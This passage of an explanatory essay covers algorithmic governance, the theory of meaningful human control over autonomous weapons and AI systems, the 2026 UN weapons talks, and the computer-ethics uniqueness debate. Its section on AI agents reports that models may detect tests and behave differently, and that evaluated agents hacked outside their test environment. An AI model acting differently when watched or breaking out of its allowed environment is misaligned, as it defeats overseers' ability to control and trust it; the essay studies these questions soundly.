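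One could object that people design every algorithm, so the designers are the real rulers. Danaher replies that the designers may not understand their system either, especially if it learns or depends on many other programs. Even if they do, the public is still ruled in a way it cannot understand, by the designers instead of the algorithm.

He does not want to abolish these systems. They can help an understaffed tax authority catch evaders, and they might treat minorities more fairly than officials with unconscious biases do, although designers can build bias into them. Here he treats opacity as one disadvantage to weigh against such benefits, whereas in his main argument he claims that legitimate procedures *must* be comprehensible. The first claim is weaker and easier to believe, and it implies that good enough results could sometimes justify an opaque procedure.

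Danaher considers four remedies:

- **Human review.** European law already gave people some protection against fully automated decisions. Quite apart from how well reviewers do in practice, Danaher thinks that they may be unable to follow some systems at all, and that citizens would need experts to explain the rest.
- **Better minds.** He had earlier proposed drugs or implants to improve people's reasoning. He now thinks that modest improvements would not let anyone follow a system that sorts billions of items of data.
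- **Watching the officials.** Citizens could use cameras and other devices to monitor those in power. This would give them more data but not more understanding.
- **Personal AI assistants.** Most people would depend on someone else to build theirs. In human-computer chess teams, the best players were sometimes a handicap because they second-guessed the computer too much, so an assistant might teach people to defer. Danaher also considers merging people with machines, but thinks this speculative and possibly the end of the individual agent whose participation he wants to protect.

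He settles on a combination of the first two. The law could limit governments to systems that people can review, and enhancement might then keep review from becoming something only experts can do. He is not optimistic that the enhancement will come in time.

Danaher may be asking for more than he needs. Few defendants can assess DNA evidence, but one with a good lawyer and an independent expert can contest it. He regards relying on experts this way as a compromise that people should overcome if they can. Still, an expert who works for the citizen is much less worrying than one who works only for the agency.

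### A parole decision

A hypothetical parole board uses a learned model to estimate the probability that a prisoner will commit a serious crime within two years of release. The model has predicted this better than board members have for ten years, but nobody can explain its individual estimates. Officials propose to release everyone below 20 per cent and hold everyone else, without hearings. One man's estimate is 25 per cent, so he would stay in prison under the proposal.

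Weizenbaum would reject the proposal because he thought computers should not make judicial decisions, even when they get them right. Moor would first look at the record, which is missing many outcomes. If the board released 600 of 1,000 prisoners, officials can check the model's predictions against what those 600 did, but nobody knows what the other 400 would have done if released.

Moor would also want people to set the 20 per cent limit, because it contains a judgement about values. Suppose officials think that one serious crime is four times as bad as holding one harmless prisoner for another two years. If *p* is the probability of a crime, release does less expected harm when

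4 × *p* < 1 − *p*, that is, when *p* < 0.2

If they thought a crime only twice as bad, the limit would be one in three, and the man would go free. Once people had openly settled on this ratio, Moor could accept letting the model decide, and even forbidding overrides if they made the results worse. But this assumes that parole is only a matter of prediction. If the board must also consider whether the man has changed or has served long enough, the standard is fuzzy, and Moor would want justifications that this model cannot give.

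Kuflik's conditions would allow the board to defer to the model as long as the board regularly reviewed the results and could stop using the model. But after ten years without hearings, its members might no longer know enough about prisoners to review the results well. One could also extend Kuflik's second complaint to parole and say that a community that keeps a man locked up owes him an explanation from a person.

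Danaher's objection would stand even if the board audited the model every month, because the man could not dispute the factors that counted against him. If officials replaced the model with a short published list of points for age, past convictions and conduct in prison, he could check his score and challenge a mistake. That would meet much of Danaher's objection, even if the list predicted slightly less well. Moor might prefer the opaque model if its record was much better. Weizenbaum would reject the list as well as the model, because both are calculations.

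He does not consider the harm his refusal could do. If the board is worse than the model at telling who is dangerous, keeping the decision with people means more crimes, more harmless prisoners kept in their cells, or both. But he is right that parole involves more than prediction. The board could use the points list as evidence and still give the man a hearing, where he might explain that the conviction with the most points dates from when he was seventeen.

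## The view that human control can be designed into autonomous systems

Autonomous weapons can choose and attack a target without further human action. Most of the diplomats and campaigners who worried about them agreed that people should stay in control, but could not say what this required once a weapon was on its way. The theory of meaningful human control began as an answer. Its defenders think engineers and institutions can build a system so that, without a person behind every decision, it responds to human reasons even while nobody is directing it, and somebody can fairly answer for what it does.

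### A light and a button

The British campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in April 2013, in a paper on British government policy towards "killer robots". The government had promised that its weapons would always be under human control, but Article 36 thought this promise settled very little and asked for *meaningful* human control over each individual attack. Later that year the states party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that bans or restricts weapons considered indiscriminate or too injurious, took up the subject. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, experts met informally in each of the next three years. Diplomats soon adopted the phrase. Denmark, for example, declared that all use of force must remain under meaningful human control.

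The word "meaningful" in "meaningful human control" was meant to exclude control in name only. For example, an operator might sit at a desk with a light and a button. When a computer finds a target, the light goes on, she presses the button, and a missile launches. No missile launches unless she presses the button, so she is what military writers call a human "in the loop". But she knows nothing about the target and cannot ask for a second look. The army could replace her with a switch that closes whenever the light comes on, and the missiles would hit the same targets.

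In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) discuss the button example, which they take from two American defence researchers, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre. The operator can affect one part of the process, but other parts may matter more, and she lacks the information and options to use her own part well. Even a person with more influence may be unable to respond sensibly under pressure, or may misjudge what the machine can do. Criminal courts also usually require knowledge, intention and opportunity, so a government that holds the operator responsible may have chosen someone no court could fairly convict.

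Calling a person "on the loop", meaning she monitors the weapon and can step in, does not establish how much control she has either. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026) points out that these labels are not agreed legal categories, and that the degree of control depends on the weapon's design, how an army uses it and whether anyone can intervene before it strikes.

Lawyers and ethicists proposed different remedies. Peter Asaro wanted a person to decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Mark Roorda thought commanders could keep control without such a decision, provided they followed NATO's procedures for choosing targets and weapons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven thought nobody could judge such proposals without first knowing what control is.

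### From self-control to control of a machine

They drew on an older debate about when people control their own actions. Some philosophers hold that people are responsible for an action only if they have a special power to choose that is free of ordinary causes. On that view, giving part of a decision to a machine might end human responsibility for that part, since a machine has no such power. *Compatibilists* think responsibility requires only that an action have the right kind of causes. Two of them, John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, called the right kind *guidance control*.

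Guidance control has two requirements. The first is that the person acts through a process that responds to reasons in a good range of circumstances. An agoraphobic man may see from his window that a neighbour has collapsed in the street. He knows he should help and could do so safely, but his fear keeps him indoors. A lazy man might also stay inside, but he would go out if the person in the street were his daughter. The lazy man's decision responds to reasons, though not as well as it should, so we can blame him, but we would be much slower to blame the agoraphobic man.

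The second requirement, ownership, is that the process must be the person's own. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin meets this requirement, because she knows what she is relying on and cannot blame the coin for the result. A brainwashed person may respond to reasons perfectly well but does not meet it, because those reasons are somebody else's.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven then treat the machine as part of the process by which people act. A commander already decides with the help of staff officers, maps and radar, so they see no reason to limit that process to what happens in her head. This is the boldest step in their account, because a process that belonged to one person may now be shared by a ministry, a contractor and a crew who make and run a weapon without ever meeting. Their two conditions are meant to ensure that Fischer and Ravizza's requirements still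 hold when many people share the process.

### Wolves, huskies and snow

They draw the first condition from the philosopher Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. In their example, you are watching Federer play Nadal in a Wimbledon final and go to the kitchen when Federer is close to winning. You return to see him serving for the match and switch off the television, certain that he is champion. But rain had stopped play, and the BBC was showing last year's final. Play later resumed and Federer won. Your belief was true and you had good grounds for it, but you did not *know* that he had won, because you would have believed it even if he had lost.

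Nozick therefore required more than a true belief. Knowledge also has to pass two tests about what would happen if things were different:

- If the claim were false, the person would not believe it.
- If the claim were true, the person would believe it.

A weapon's sensors, for example, must register children at the target if any are there and must not register them if none are. No sensor does this every time, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people may have to set a threshold for how reliable the sensors must be.

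The *tracking condition* requires a system to respond to both the relevant facts and the relevant human moral reasons. If a commander has good reason to call off an attack when children are present, a weapon that strikes anyway fails the condition, whether or not it detected the children.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate the half about facts with a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It did very well, but it was tracking the wrong property. Most of the wolves in its training photographs stood in snow and the huskies did not, so the program had learned to detect snow. It would identify a husky in snow as a wolf and a wolf on grass as a husky.

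In 2016, Marco Ribeiro and two colleagues trained a program to tell wolves from huskies, deliberately choosing photographs that would make it rely on snow in the background. They wanted to see whether people would notice this fault. They showed ten of the program's answers, two of them wrong, to 27 students who had taken a course in machine learning, and 10 of the students trusted the program. After the students saw which parts of each picture had determined the answer, only 3 did. So a record of mostly correct answers can mislead even people with some training, though an explanation can help them if it shows something as easy to recognise as snow.

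### Who has to understand the machine

The *tracing condition* comes from ownership. A drunk driver may be unable to control his car when he crashes, but we can trace his responsibility to his decision to drink when he knew he would be driving. If someone had secretly drugged his tea, we would trace responsibility to that person instead.

Responsibility for what a machine does can trace back to many people. A pilot who relies on a collision-avoidance system should check beforehand, or have others check, that it will let her do what she ought to do in an emergency. But she also has to trust engineers, inspectors and mechanics. If she did her part and they did not do theirs, they are responsible. Designers therefore have a duty to build systems that users can reasonably check.

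Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require at least one person involved in designing or using the system to be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be in a position to understand that others may rightly blame him or her for those effects. If programmers know a weapon's weaknesses but think the army is responsible for its use, while commanders accept responsibility but overrate the weapon, nobody meets the condition, and a responsibility gap results even though nobody meant any harm.

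A commander who talks to the programmer would learn the system's weaknesses and so meet the requirement herself. This answers the objection that organisations divide knowledge all the time and that communication between the two should be enough. The requirement is meant to prevent harm as well as to identify someone to blame afterwards, and a person who knows about a danger and regards it as her responsibility is much more likely to act before anything goes wrong.

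This requirement is demanding. Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, listed what a general would have to consider before using an autonomous weapon, including how well it could comply with the law on that particular battlefield, whether her staff could switch it off at once and whether the enemy could tamper with its software. This is also why Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think that Roorda's procedures are not enough. An official procedure cannot ensure that a commander understands all this, even if it requires her to.

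### A benefit-fraud system

Both conditions also apply outside warfare. Suppose a benefits agency trains a model on 2,000 past investigations, half of which found fraud. In those records, 900 of the 1,000 fraudsters had declared working hours that varied a lot from month to month, as had 100 of the 1,000 honest claimants. The model learns to flag anyone with irregular hours. This is correct in 1,800 of the 2,000 cases, so the agency reports 90 per cent accuracy.

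The model flags all 100 honest people with irregular hours, such as warehouse staff on changing shifts, and misses all 100 fraudsters who report the same false figure every month. It treats irregular hours as a sign of fraud, much as an image classifier can label a husky a wolf because there is snow in the picture. The agency could have found this out by running the model on an honest claimant's record, changing only her hours, and checking whether the result changed.

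If the agency's engineers then added payroll records so that the model responded to false declarations, the system would take account of the relevant facts but might still not respond to the relevant reasons. For example, the law might require an official to consider whether a family has other money before stopping a payment, while the software stops it as soon as the model flags a claim. The software would then ignore something the legislature considered important, no matter how good it was at finding fraud.

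The Australian benefit software failed on this point once Parliament amended the law. Until then its cancellations had matched the statute, but only in the way the television viewer's belief matched the result at Wimbledon.

In the imaginary agency, tracing could fail as well. An analyst at the company that built the model might know about the shift workers but think that the agency decides who loses money. The agency's director might accept that this is her decision but have read only that the model is 90 per cent accurate. They could fix this without new technology if the analyst showed her the results for shift workers and she refused to start the system until those results improved.

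### Control without obedience or good ends

The tracking condition requires a system to respond to human reasons, but these need not be the operator's. A system can therefore be under meaningful human control even when it disobeys its user. A self-driving car that keeps to the speed limit when its passenger is late is responding to the reasons of the lawmakers who set the limit. If a caseworker tells a fraud-detection system to flag a neighbour he has quarrelled with, the system is under better control if it refuses than if it complies.

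This is reasonable, but it is uncomfortable when applied to Australia's home care scheme, where assessors cannot change a result they think is clinically wrong. The scheme could still meet the tracking condition if its algorithms faithfully followed the legislature's reasons. Anyone who wants the professional in the room to have operational control has to argue for that separately.

A system can also be under meaningful human control when someone uses it for bad ends. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a commander who knows that her weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and uses it for an unlawful attack to gain a military advantage. The weapon responds to her reasons, even though they are wrong, and she understands what she is doing. They conclude that she is plainly guilty and that both conditions for meaningful human control are met.

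Whether operators have meaningful control of an autonomous weapon can depend on details that outsiders rarely learn. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone hit a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. According to Outlook India's report of a New York Times investigation, operators directed the drone to the station, and software on board then selected the exact target, apparently some propane tanks. The operators probably had meaningful control of the attack if they wanted to hit the tanks and knew what the software would look for, but they did not if they had no idea what it would choose. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which oversees humanitarian law in war, warns in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) that users of such weapons will probably not know who or what they will strike, or when and where.

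### Whose reasons, and which

The examples of the car and the unlawful attack are hard to reconcile. Both systems are under control because they follow the "relevant" reasons, but for the car these are society's reasons rather than its passenger's, and for the weapon they are the commander's rather than society's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven acknowledge that people can agree on everything a system does and still disagree about whether it meets the tracking condition, because they disagree about which norms it should follow.

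In *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness* (2020), Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio discuss dual-mode cars, which a person can either drive or hand over to the computer. They arrange reasons by how close they are to the car's movements. An intention, such as turning left now, is closest. A plan, such as getting home by six, is further away, and general norms and values, such as road safety, are further still. The intention to turn is normally the driver's, while the norms may come from legislators and the wider public. A car might respond perfectly to the driver's steering but badly to traffic law, or the other way round.

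The scheme is useful for identifying the decisions designers have to make, but it doesn't provide the answers. For example, if a sleepy driver seizes the wheel to avoid a cardboard box, designers need to have decided whether the car should let him swerve towards the next lane. His intention to avoid the box is the closest reason, but he presumably cares more about staying alive. Someone has to settle in advance which reason prevails, and a carmaker, an insurer and a road safety agency may disagree.

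In *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (2022), Herman Veluwenkamp asked which kind of reason matters for control. Philosophers commonly distinguish the reasons that motivate a person from the reasons that count in favour of an action. A manager at the benefits agency might want the model to flag foreign surnames because he believes that foreigners cheat, which motivates him but does not justify the flagging. A model that discriminates as he wishes is under his control if motives are what matter, but not if only good reasons do. In the second case, the engineers need to know which reasons are good before they can say whether anyone is in control.

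Neither reading explains everything people want the theory to explain. Reading "reasons" as motives explains why the commander is guilty, since the weapon did what she wanted, but reading them as good reasons explains why anyone would campaign for meaningful human control. It would probably be clearer to say that people have control when the system follows their motives, and to judge separately whether their aims are acceptable. The phrase "meaningful human control" would then lose some of its appeal, because a government could truthfully apply it to an indiscriminate weapon.

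### Building it and checking it

In *Meaningful human control: actionable properties for AI system development* (first published in 2022), Luciano Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues turned the two conditions into four properties that engineers can aim for. Designers should state explicitly the morally sensitive situations in which the system may operate. The people and the machine should represent the task in compatible ways. Nobody should be responsible for more than they have the ability and authority to control. The system's actions should be explicitly linked to the actions of people who know they are responsible.

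At the benefits agency, the first property might mean that the model handles only claimants with payroll records and sends everyone else to a caseworker. The second would rule out a screen that displays "high risk" when the model has measured only irregular hours. The third would bar the agency from blaming a clerk who has no power to restore a payment. The agency could meet the fourth by recording who approved the model and each later change to it.

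Engineers can also change the surroundings instead of the machine. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that a car that cannot deal safely with cyclists might still be under human control in a lane that cyclists cannot enter. Providing such a lane is often easier than designing the car to handle cyclists, but it only works where a city has room for one.

It is harder to check that a learned model meets the tracking condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that a system should respond to reasons "demonstrably and verifiably", but the condition covers situations that have not occurred, and nobody can look up a large model's response to them in its weights. Engineers have to rely mainly on tests. If a model passes *n* independent tests without a failure, they can be 95 per cent confident that

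failure rate < about 3 ÷ *n*

After 3,000 faultless tests, the error rate could still be as high as one in 1,000. An agency that handles a million claims a year could therefore make up to 1,000 mistakes annually. The calculation holds only if the real cases resemble the tests. For example, testing a system on 3,000 photographs of wolves in snow would not show whether it could recognize a wolf on grass.

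Tests are better at showing that a model fails the condition than that it meets it. One well-chosen picture of a husky in snow is enough to expose the fault. Engineers can therefore learn a lot by changing one feature at a time, as with the shift workers' hours, and by studying what happens inside the model. They can gather good evidence that a model tracks what it should within a limited range of situations, but nobody knows how to gather it for every situation a general-purpose model might face.

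### AI agents

AI agents are programs, usually built on a language model, that carry out multi-step tasks by using other software. They greatly widen the range of possible situations, because an agent with access to a web browser and a company's files may do things nobody listed beforehand. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues concluded in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) that the risks to people grow as they give an agent more control.

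*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), by Kevin Feng and two colleagues, is closer to the design view. It treats an agent's autonomy as something developers choose separately from its capability, and describes five roles for the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An operator directs the work, an approver is consulted only about certain steps, and an observer can do little except watch the agent and stop it. Using the same model, a travel company could require a customer's approval before every payment or let the agent buy tickets freely. But the role alone does not give the customer meaningful control. An approver who sees only "Allow this action?" has little information on which to base a decision.

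Testing agents is also difficult because, unlike huskies, they may recognize that they are being tested. In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues found that leading language models could often distinguish test conversations from real use, at rates well above chance. A model that can do this might behave differently in real use, though the finding does not show that it will. Good conduct in a test is therefore weaker evidence of what the model would do outside one.

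The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 failed the tracking condition because they pursued the goal of their evaluation but did not respond to the evaluators' obvious intention that the hacking stay inside the test environment. The tracing condition may still have been met if someone at OpenAI could foresee the danger and knew that others could blame the company's staff for it. In that case, a person was answerable for the attack even though the agents were out of control.

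### What the diplomats kept and removed

In 2023 the states in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) gave a group of government experts three years to produce, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument" (United Nations, 2025), without deciding whether it would be legally binding. The UN Secretary-General and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) had just called for a finished treaty by 2026. The campaign Stop Killer Robots complained in *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* (2023) that the states had settled for the lowest common denominator.

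The wording moved away from Article 36's phrase, "meaningful human control". By September 2025, delegates were debating the meaning of "context-appropriate human judgment and control", according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025). The group's report, adopted on 4 September 2026, refers to control and human judgment. Campaigners kept the older phrase. In March of that year, Stop Killer Robots (2026) told the delegates that meaningful responsibility was possible only with meaningful human control.

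The content of the text changed in the last hours of the talks, as well as the name. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that Russia, the United States and some others insisted on changes that weakened it. The final version no longer refers to design and development, to ethical considerations, or to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*, citing the Washington Post, adds that the two countries removed a requirement for people to review targets chosen by AI before an attack.

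The deletions removed from the text much of what Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's theory depends on. A weapon has to be fairly predictable and reliable to track human reasons. Traceability and explainability help people find who understood the weapon and check how it works, and the two philosophers wanted control to begin at the design stage.

Some of the theory remained in the group's report, however. According to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the group's chair told delegates that the report requires control and human judgment to ensure compliance with the law of armed conflict, and that people must be able to understand a weapon's use and expected effects in different circumstances. The report also restricts weapons that cannot comply with that law.

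Governments disagree about how much the idea of human control commits them to. In one United Nations transcript, Russia called human control important but wanted each state to choose its form. In another, Turkey said that the references to control set no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would agree with Turkey that constant direct control is not necessary.

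The experts made progress on which weapons the rules would cover, choosing a description based on what a weapon can do rather than what its makers intended. The chair explained that the description includes a weapon that is given a category of targets and chooses among them. A drone sent to destroy any tank it finds would therefore be covered, while one sent against a particular formation that officers had chosen might not be.

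### Appropriate levels of human judgment

The United States sought flexibility on human judgment at the September talks, according to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*. A 2023 Pentagon directive, quoted in AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026), requires autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

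This is closer to the philosophers' account than campaigners sometimes suggest. Both allow the human decision to come well before the strike, so a commander who studies an area, sets limits and launches the weapon might satisfy both. But the American phrase requires that people have the chance to use their judgment, while the tracking condition requires that the weapon then act on it. If a commander decides after careful thought to attack only tanks, but the weapon is recognising muddy ground instead, she has exercised her judgment without controlling what the weapon hits.

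The directive partly makes up for this by requiring realistic testing and training for operators. The word "appropriate" also lets the standard vary, which is sensible, since a ship under missile attack has no time for a separate decision about each missile. The obvious weakness is that the government using the weapon decides what is appropriate. But the word "relevant" in the tracking condition is almost as open to interpretation, and an army could abuse either word.

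The standard may soon change. President Trump ordered an updated directive in June 2026, but the Pentagon had not released one by late September, according to IANS. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues for an update because "autonomous weapons" has no agreed definition. The Pentagon has already revised its targeting doctrine. The April version anticipates systems in which AI initiates actions and people monitor them, and says that the speed of war may require completely autonomous systems, according to Bloomberg News' *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Article 36 found this kind of assurance inadequate in 2013.

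Companies have joined the argument over whose reasons a weapon should follow. AP reports that Anthropic wanted a contract to bar its technology from fully autonomous weapons, while Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth insisted that the Pentagon be able to use it for any purpose it considered lawful. Anthropic sued after the government tried to stop federal agencies from using its Claude models. A supplier's refusal can keep its product out of a weapon, but it also gives an unelected private company influence over military policy.

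### The November conference

The convention's review conference met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 and ended early on 21 November. Austria had warned beforehand that another mandate merely to discuss the subject would solve nothing. The states agreed on a mandate that goes further than discussion but stops short of treaty negotiation. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) reports that the expert group now has two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding.

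The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty was still possible. The Red Cross committee regretted a missed opportunity. It still wants states to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people directly, and to restrict the rest. Both have a point, since the group may now work on an actual instrument, which it could not do before, but the Secretary-General had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026 and states have not yet agreed even to negotiate one.

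Support for binding rules has grown. Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiations in September, and Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026) reports that nearly 100 pushed for the quick adoption of binding rules in November. In October, 163 states had supported a UN General Assembly committee resolution calling for negotiations. But the United States, Israel and Russia, which all produce arms, opposed binding rules, and because the convention works by consensus, any one of them can block a treaty there in 2028. Supporters could negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as governments did when they banned landmines in 1997, but it would not bind the states that stayed out.

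## Whether computers raise new moral questions or new versions of old ones

People delegated tasks, and worried about how to control whoever did them, long before computers existed. Courts and legislatures have centuries of experience with disobedient officials, panicking markets and dogs that bite. That experience should be a good guide to controlling autonomous machines if they pose the same kind of problem, but relying on it could be a serious mistake if they raise a moral question that nobody has faced before. Philosophers have argued since the 1970s about whether computers raise new moral questions, in what they call the uniqueness debate.

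The debate began between two colleagues at Old Dominion University. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer and Information Ethics*, Walter Maner was teaching medical ethics there in 1976 when he noticed that cases often became more complicated once a computer was involved, and that some seemed wholly new. He proposed a separate field, which he called computer ethics. Deborah Johnson, who taught in Maner's department and later argued that computers are not moral agents, agreed that computers gave old problems a "new twist" but not that they created wholly new ones.

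### Maner's test

In *Is Computer Ethics Unique?*, the 1999 revision of a 1996 paper, Maner called an issue unique if it essentially involves computers, depends on some property that only computers have, and would not have arisen without them. To show that an issue was unique, he looked for a satisfactory analogy and argued that there was none. The analogy had to involve a machine other than a computer, and people had to be able to transfer their moral intuitions from it easily.

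One of Maner's examples is a hospital in Washington, D.C., whose computer counted the days since 1 January 1900 but could not store a number larger than 32,767. When the count reached 32,768 on 19 September 1989, the whole system collapsed and the staff had to work by hand. Maner rejected the analogy with a car's mechanical odometer, which returns to zero after 99,999.9 kilometres, because the rest of the car keeps working. But a single fault can also disable other machines. If a car's timing belt snaps, the engine stops at once and may be wrecked. The hospital's managers also faced a familiar moral question, since they would have had to plan for their patients' care in a power cut too.

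In another example, a bank's programmer moves half a cent a month from each of 100,000 accounts into his own. He makes 6,000 dollars a year, and no customer loses more than six cents. Maner thought this was a new kind of stealing, one that takes nothing of significant value from anyone. Yet coin clippers did much the same when they shaved slivers of silver from the coins that passed through their hands. Maner might not accept the analogy, since a pair of shears is hardly a machine, but then his claim that the theft is new depends largely on his definition.

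Copying is a better example. Someone who copies a program gets an identical version, and the owner still has the original. Maner therefore disagreed with an administrator at Brown University who had called software piracy ethically indistinguishable from shoplifting. He also rejected the photocopier as an analogy, because copies of copies get worse. But a printer who pirated a novel in the eighteenth century left the author with the manuscript, and if he set the type carefully, his readers got every word. Computers made this kind of copying nearly free and available to everyone.

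Complexity is the example that bears most directly on control. Engineers can use the laws of physics to predict how an aeroplane will fly, but Maner pointed out that no such laws govern software. Testing every possible entry in a simple form with a name, an address and a phone number would take about 10⁶⁶ tests. Programmers also cannot safely infer how a program will handle the cases they skip. Maner quotes the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who observed that small changes to most machines have small effects, while changing a single bit of a program can have drastic ones. An engineer who knows that a bridge will hold 40 tonnes can be confident that it will hold 20, but the hospital's program worked for every number up to 32,767 and failed at 32,768.

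Maner (1996) concluded that where analogies fail, people have to discover new moral values and formulate new moral principles. The philosopher Herman Tavani objects, according to course notes from WelTec, a New Zealand polytechnic, that a technology can have unique features without raising unique ethical issues. Cars, for example, raised the question of whether a driver who hits a pedestrian must stop, but the duty to help someone you have injured is much older than the car.

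### New species of old problems

Johnson, in *Sorting Out the Uniqueness of Computer-Ethical Issues*, called the moral problems computers raise "new species of traditional moral issues". She argued that they always involve familiar ideas such as privacy, harm and responsibility, but that the computer adds a feature that makes the usual rules hard to apply. She imagined creatures from outer space who look human but sometimes behave strangely. We could call their behaviour immoral only if it resembled something we already condemn, such as lying or killing. This shows that people have to recognise a problem as a moral one before they can discuss it, but not that they already have a principle good enough to solve it.

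Johnson is less conservative than she may sound, because she rejected the view that people can settle such questions by mechanically applying existing rules. When programmers first wanted to own their software, lawyers could treat a program as the expression of an idea, which copyright protects, as a process, which a patent protects, or as a series of mental steps, which perhaps nobody should own. None of these answers was already correct, so by choosing one, lawyers partly decided what software was. Johnson added that people who always apply old rules unchanged assume the old arrangements were ideal.

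In her account, computers change the physical means by which people act, and this can change an act's moral character. Spoken words normally vanish unless someone remembers them, but the same words in an e-mail remain until someone deletes them. A shop could always have recorded each customer's purchases by hand, and computers only made this much easier. Launching a computer virus, by contrast, was inconceivable before computers existed.

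### Policy vacuums and invisible operations

In 1979, Moor asked which decisions computers should never make. In *What Is Computer Ethics?* (1985), he explained why computers raise so many such questions. He thought computers were "logically malleable", meaning that people can make them do anything that can be described as inputs, outputs and the logical steps between them. People therefore keep gaining abilities that no rules cover, and he called these gaps *policy vacuums*. Often people also don't yet understand the thing they want to regulate, as with the ownership of software, and he called this a *conceptual muddle*. Stealing an office computer creates neither, so Moor did not count it as a problem of computer ethics.

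Computers can also change which question people need to ask. During the 1984 American presidential election, television networks used computer projections to announce the winner while people were still voting in more than half the states. People had been asking how well computers count votes, but now they had to ask what makes an election fair.

*The history of digital ethics* (2025) quotes Moor's prediction that work on computers would leave ethical theory "recognizable but reconfigured". This puts him between Maner and Johnson, probably closer to Johnson. *On the Nonexistence of Computer Ethics* (1990), by contrast, defends the "curmudgeonly thesis" that there is no such subject, and that computers should be of no particular interest to moral theorists.

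Moor's most useful observation for understanding control is that people rarely see what a computer is doing. One of the three kinds of invisibility he described, *invisible abuse*, is deliberate. A Texas oil company could not understand why a rival always outbid it for drilling rights in Alaska until it discovered that someone was tapping its data lines. Moor also mentioned a programmer who took fractions of a cent from a bank, but unlike Maner, he called this ordinary stealing. He thought it relevant to computer ethics because banks needed a policy for detecting it.

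*Invisible programming values* are judgements that programmers build into a program, sometimes without noticing. American Airlines' reservation system, SABRE, sometimes suggested an American Airlines flight when a better flight was available. Even a programmer who wanted to be fair would have had to decide whether to list the airlines alphabetically and how many flights to show at once. When a reactor partly melted down at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in the United States in 1979, the operators faced several independent faults at the same time, which their training simulator had never produced.

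*Invisible complex calculation* is calculation too large for anyone to check in full. In 1976 mathematicians at the University of Illinois used more than a thousand hours of computer time to prove that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no neighbouring regions match. A person can examine any step of the computer's work but not all of it.

An auditor with access to the code can catch a thief. A value hidden in a program is harder to find, because there may be no culprit and nobody may remember choosing it. People can only decide how far to trust a calculation like the map proof. Moor saw that people could not simply get rid of this invisibility, because a computer would be of little use if someone had to inspect everything it did.

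### Five positions and what would prove them

*Mapping the foundationalist debate in computer ethics* (Floridi and Sanders, 2002) sorts the views into five positions. Its objections suggest what the defenders of each position would need to show, though it doesn't set out a test for each.

| Position | What its defenders believe | What would count as proof |
|---|---|---|
| No resolution | Ethical questions about computing have no answers | Informed people go on disagreeing, and no law or code settles anything |
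| Professional | Computer ethics is the ethics of one occupation | Well-trained, conscientious programmers can solve the problems |
| Radical | Computers raise unique issues that need their own approach | At least one issue that plainly has no precedent |
| Conservative | Existing theories are enough, with some adaptation | Those theories give good answers in case after case |
| Innovative | Computing should change ethical theory itself | A theory inspired by computing explains something that older theories miss |

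The view that questions in computer ethics have no answers came partly from Donn Parker, who had people vote on the ethics of various scenarios and took their disagreement as evidence that computer ethics did not exist. Floridi and Sanders replied that people can disagree about a question that has an answer, as supporters do about who will win a cricket match. Donald Gotterbarn's view of computer ethics as professional ethics helped to produce useful codes of conduct, but a code for programmers can't settle how much a benefits agency should know about its claimants.

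Floridi and Sanders found that none of Maner's examples was "uncontroversially unique". This standard is harsh, because one stubborn critic can make any example controversial. They had a better objection, that even a unique topic would not necessarily need its own discipline. They also argued that Johnson's comparison with species doesn't determine how different a problem must be before it needs a new theory, and that she did not specify which existing theory to apply.

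Their own position, the innovative one, is an *information ethics* in which everything that exists is an information object with some claim to respect, and damage to it is an evil. They admitted that this is not immediately useful for specific problems. Deleting a computer virus, for example, destroys an information object. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that other considerations can override such an object's worth, but these would presumably be familiar ones, such as the harm the virus does to people. The same considerations explain what was wrong with Australia's unlawful benefit cancellations, so the new theory has little to add about control.

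### Three meanings of "distinct"

People in this debate often misunderstand each other because they mean different things by "unique" or "distinct". Himma (2007), in *Foundational issues in information ethics*, separated several claims that others had treated as one, including the claim that existing theories fail to cover a problem and the claim that they cover it but people cannot see how.

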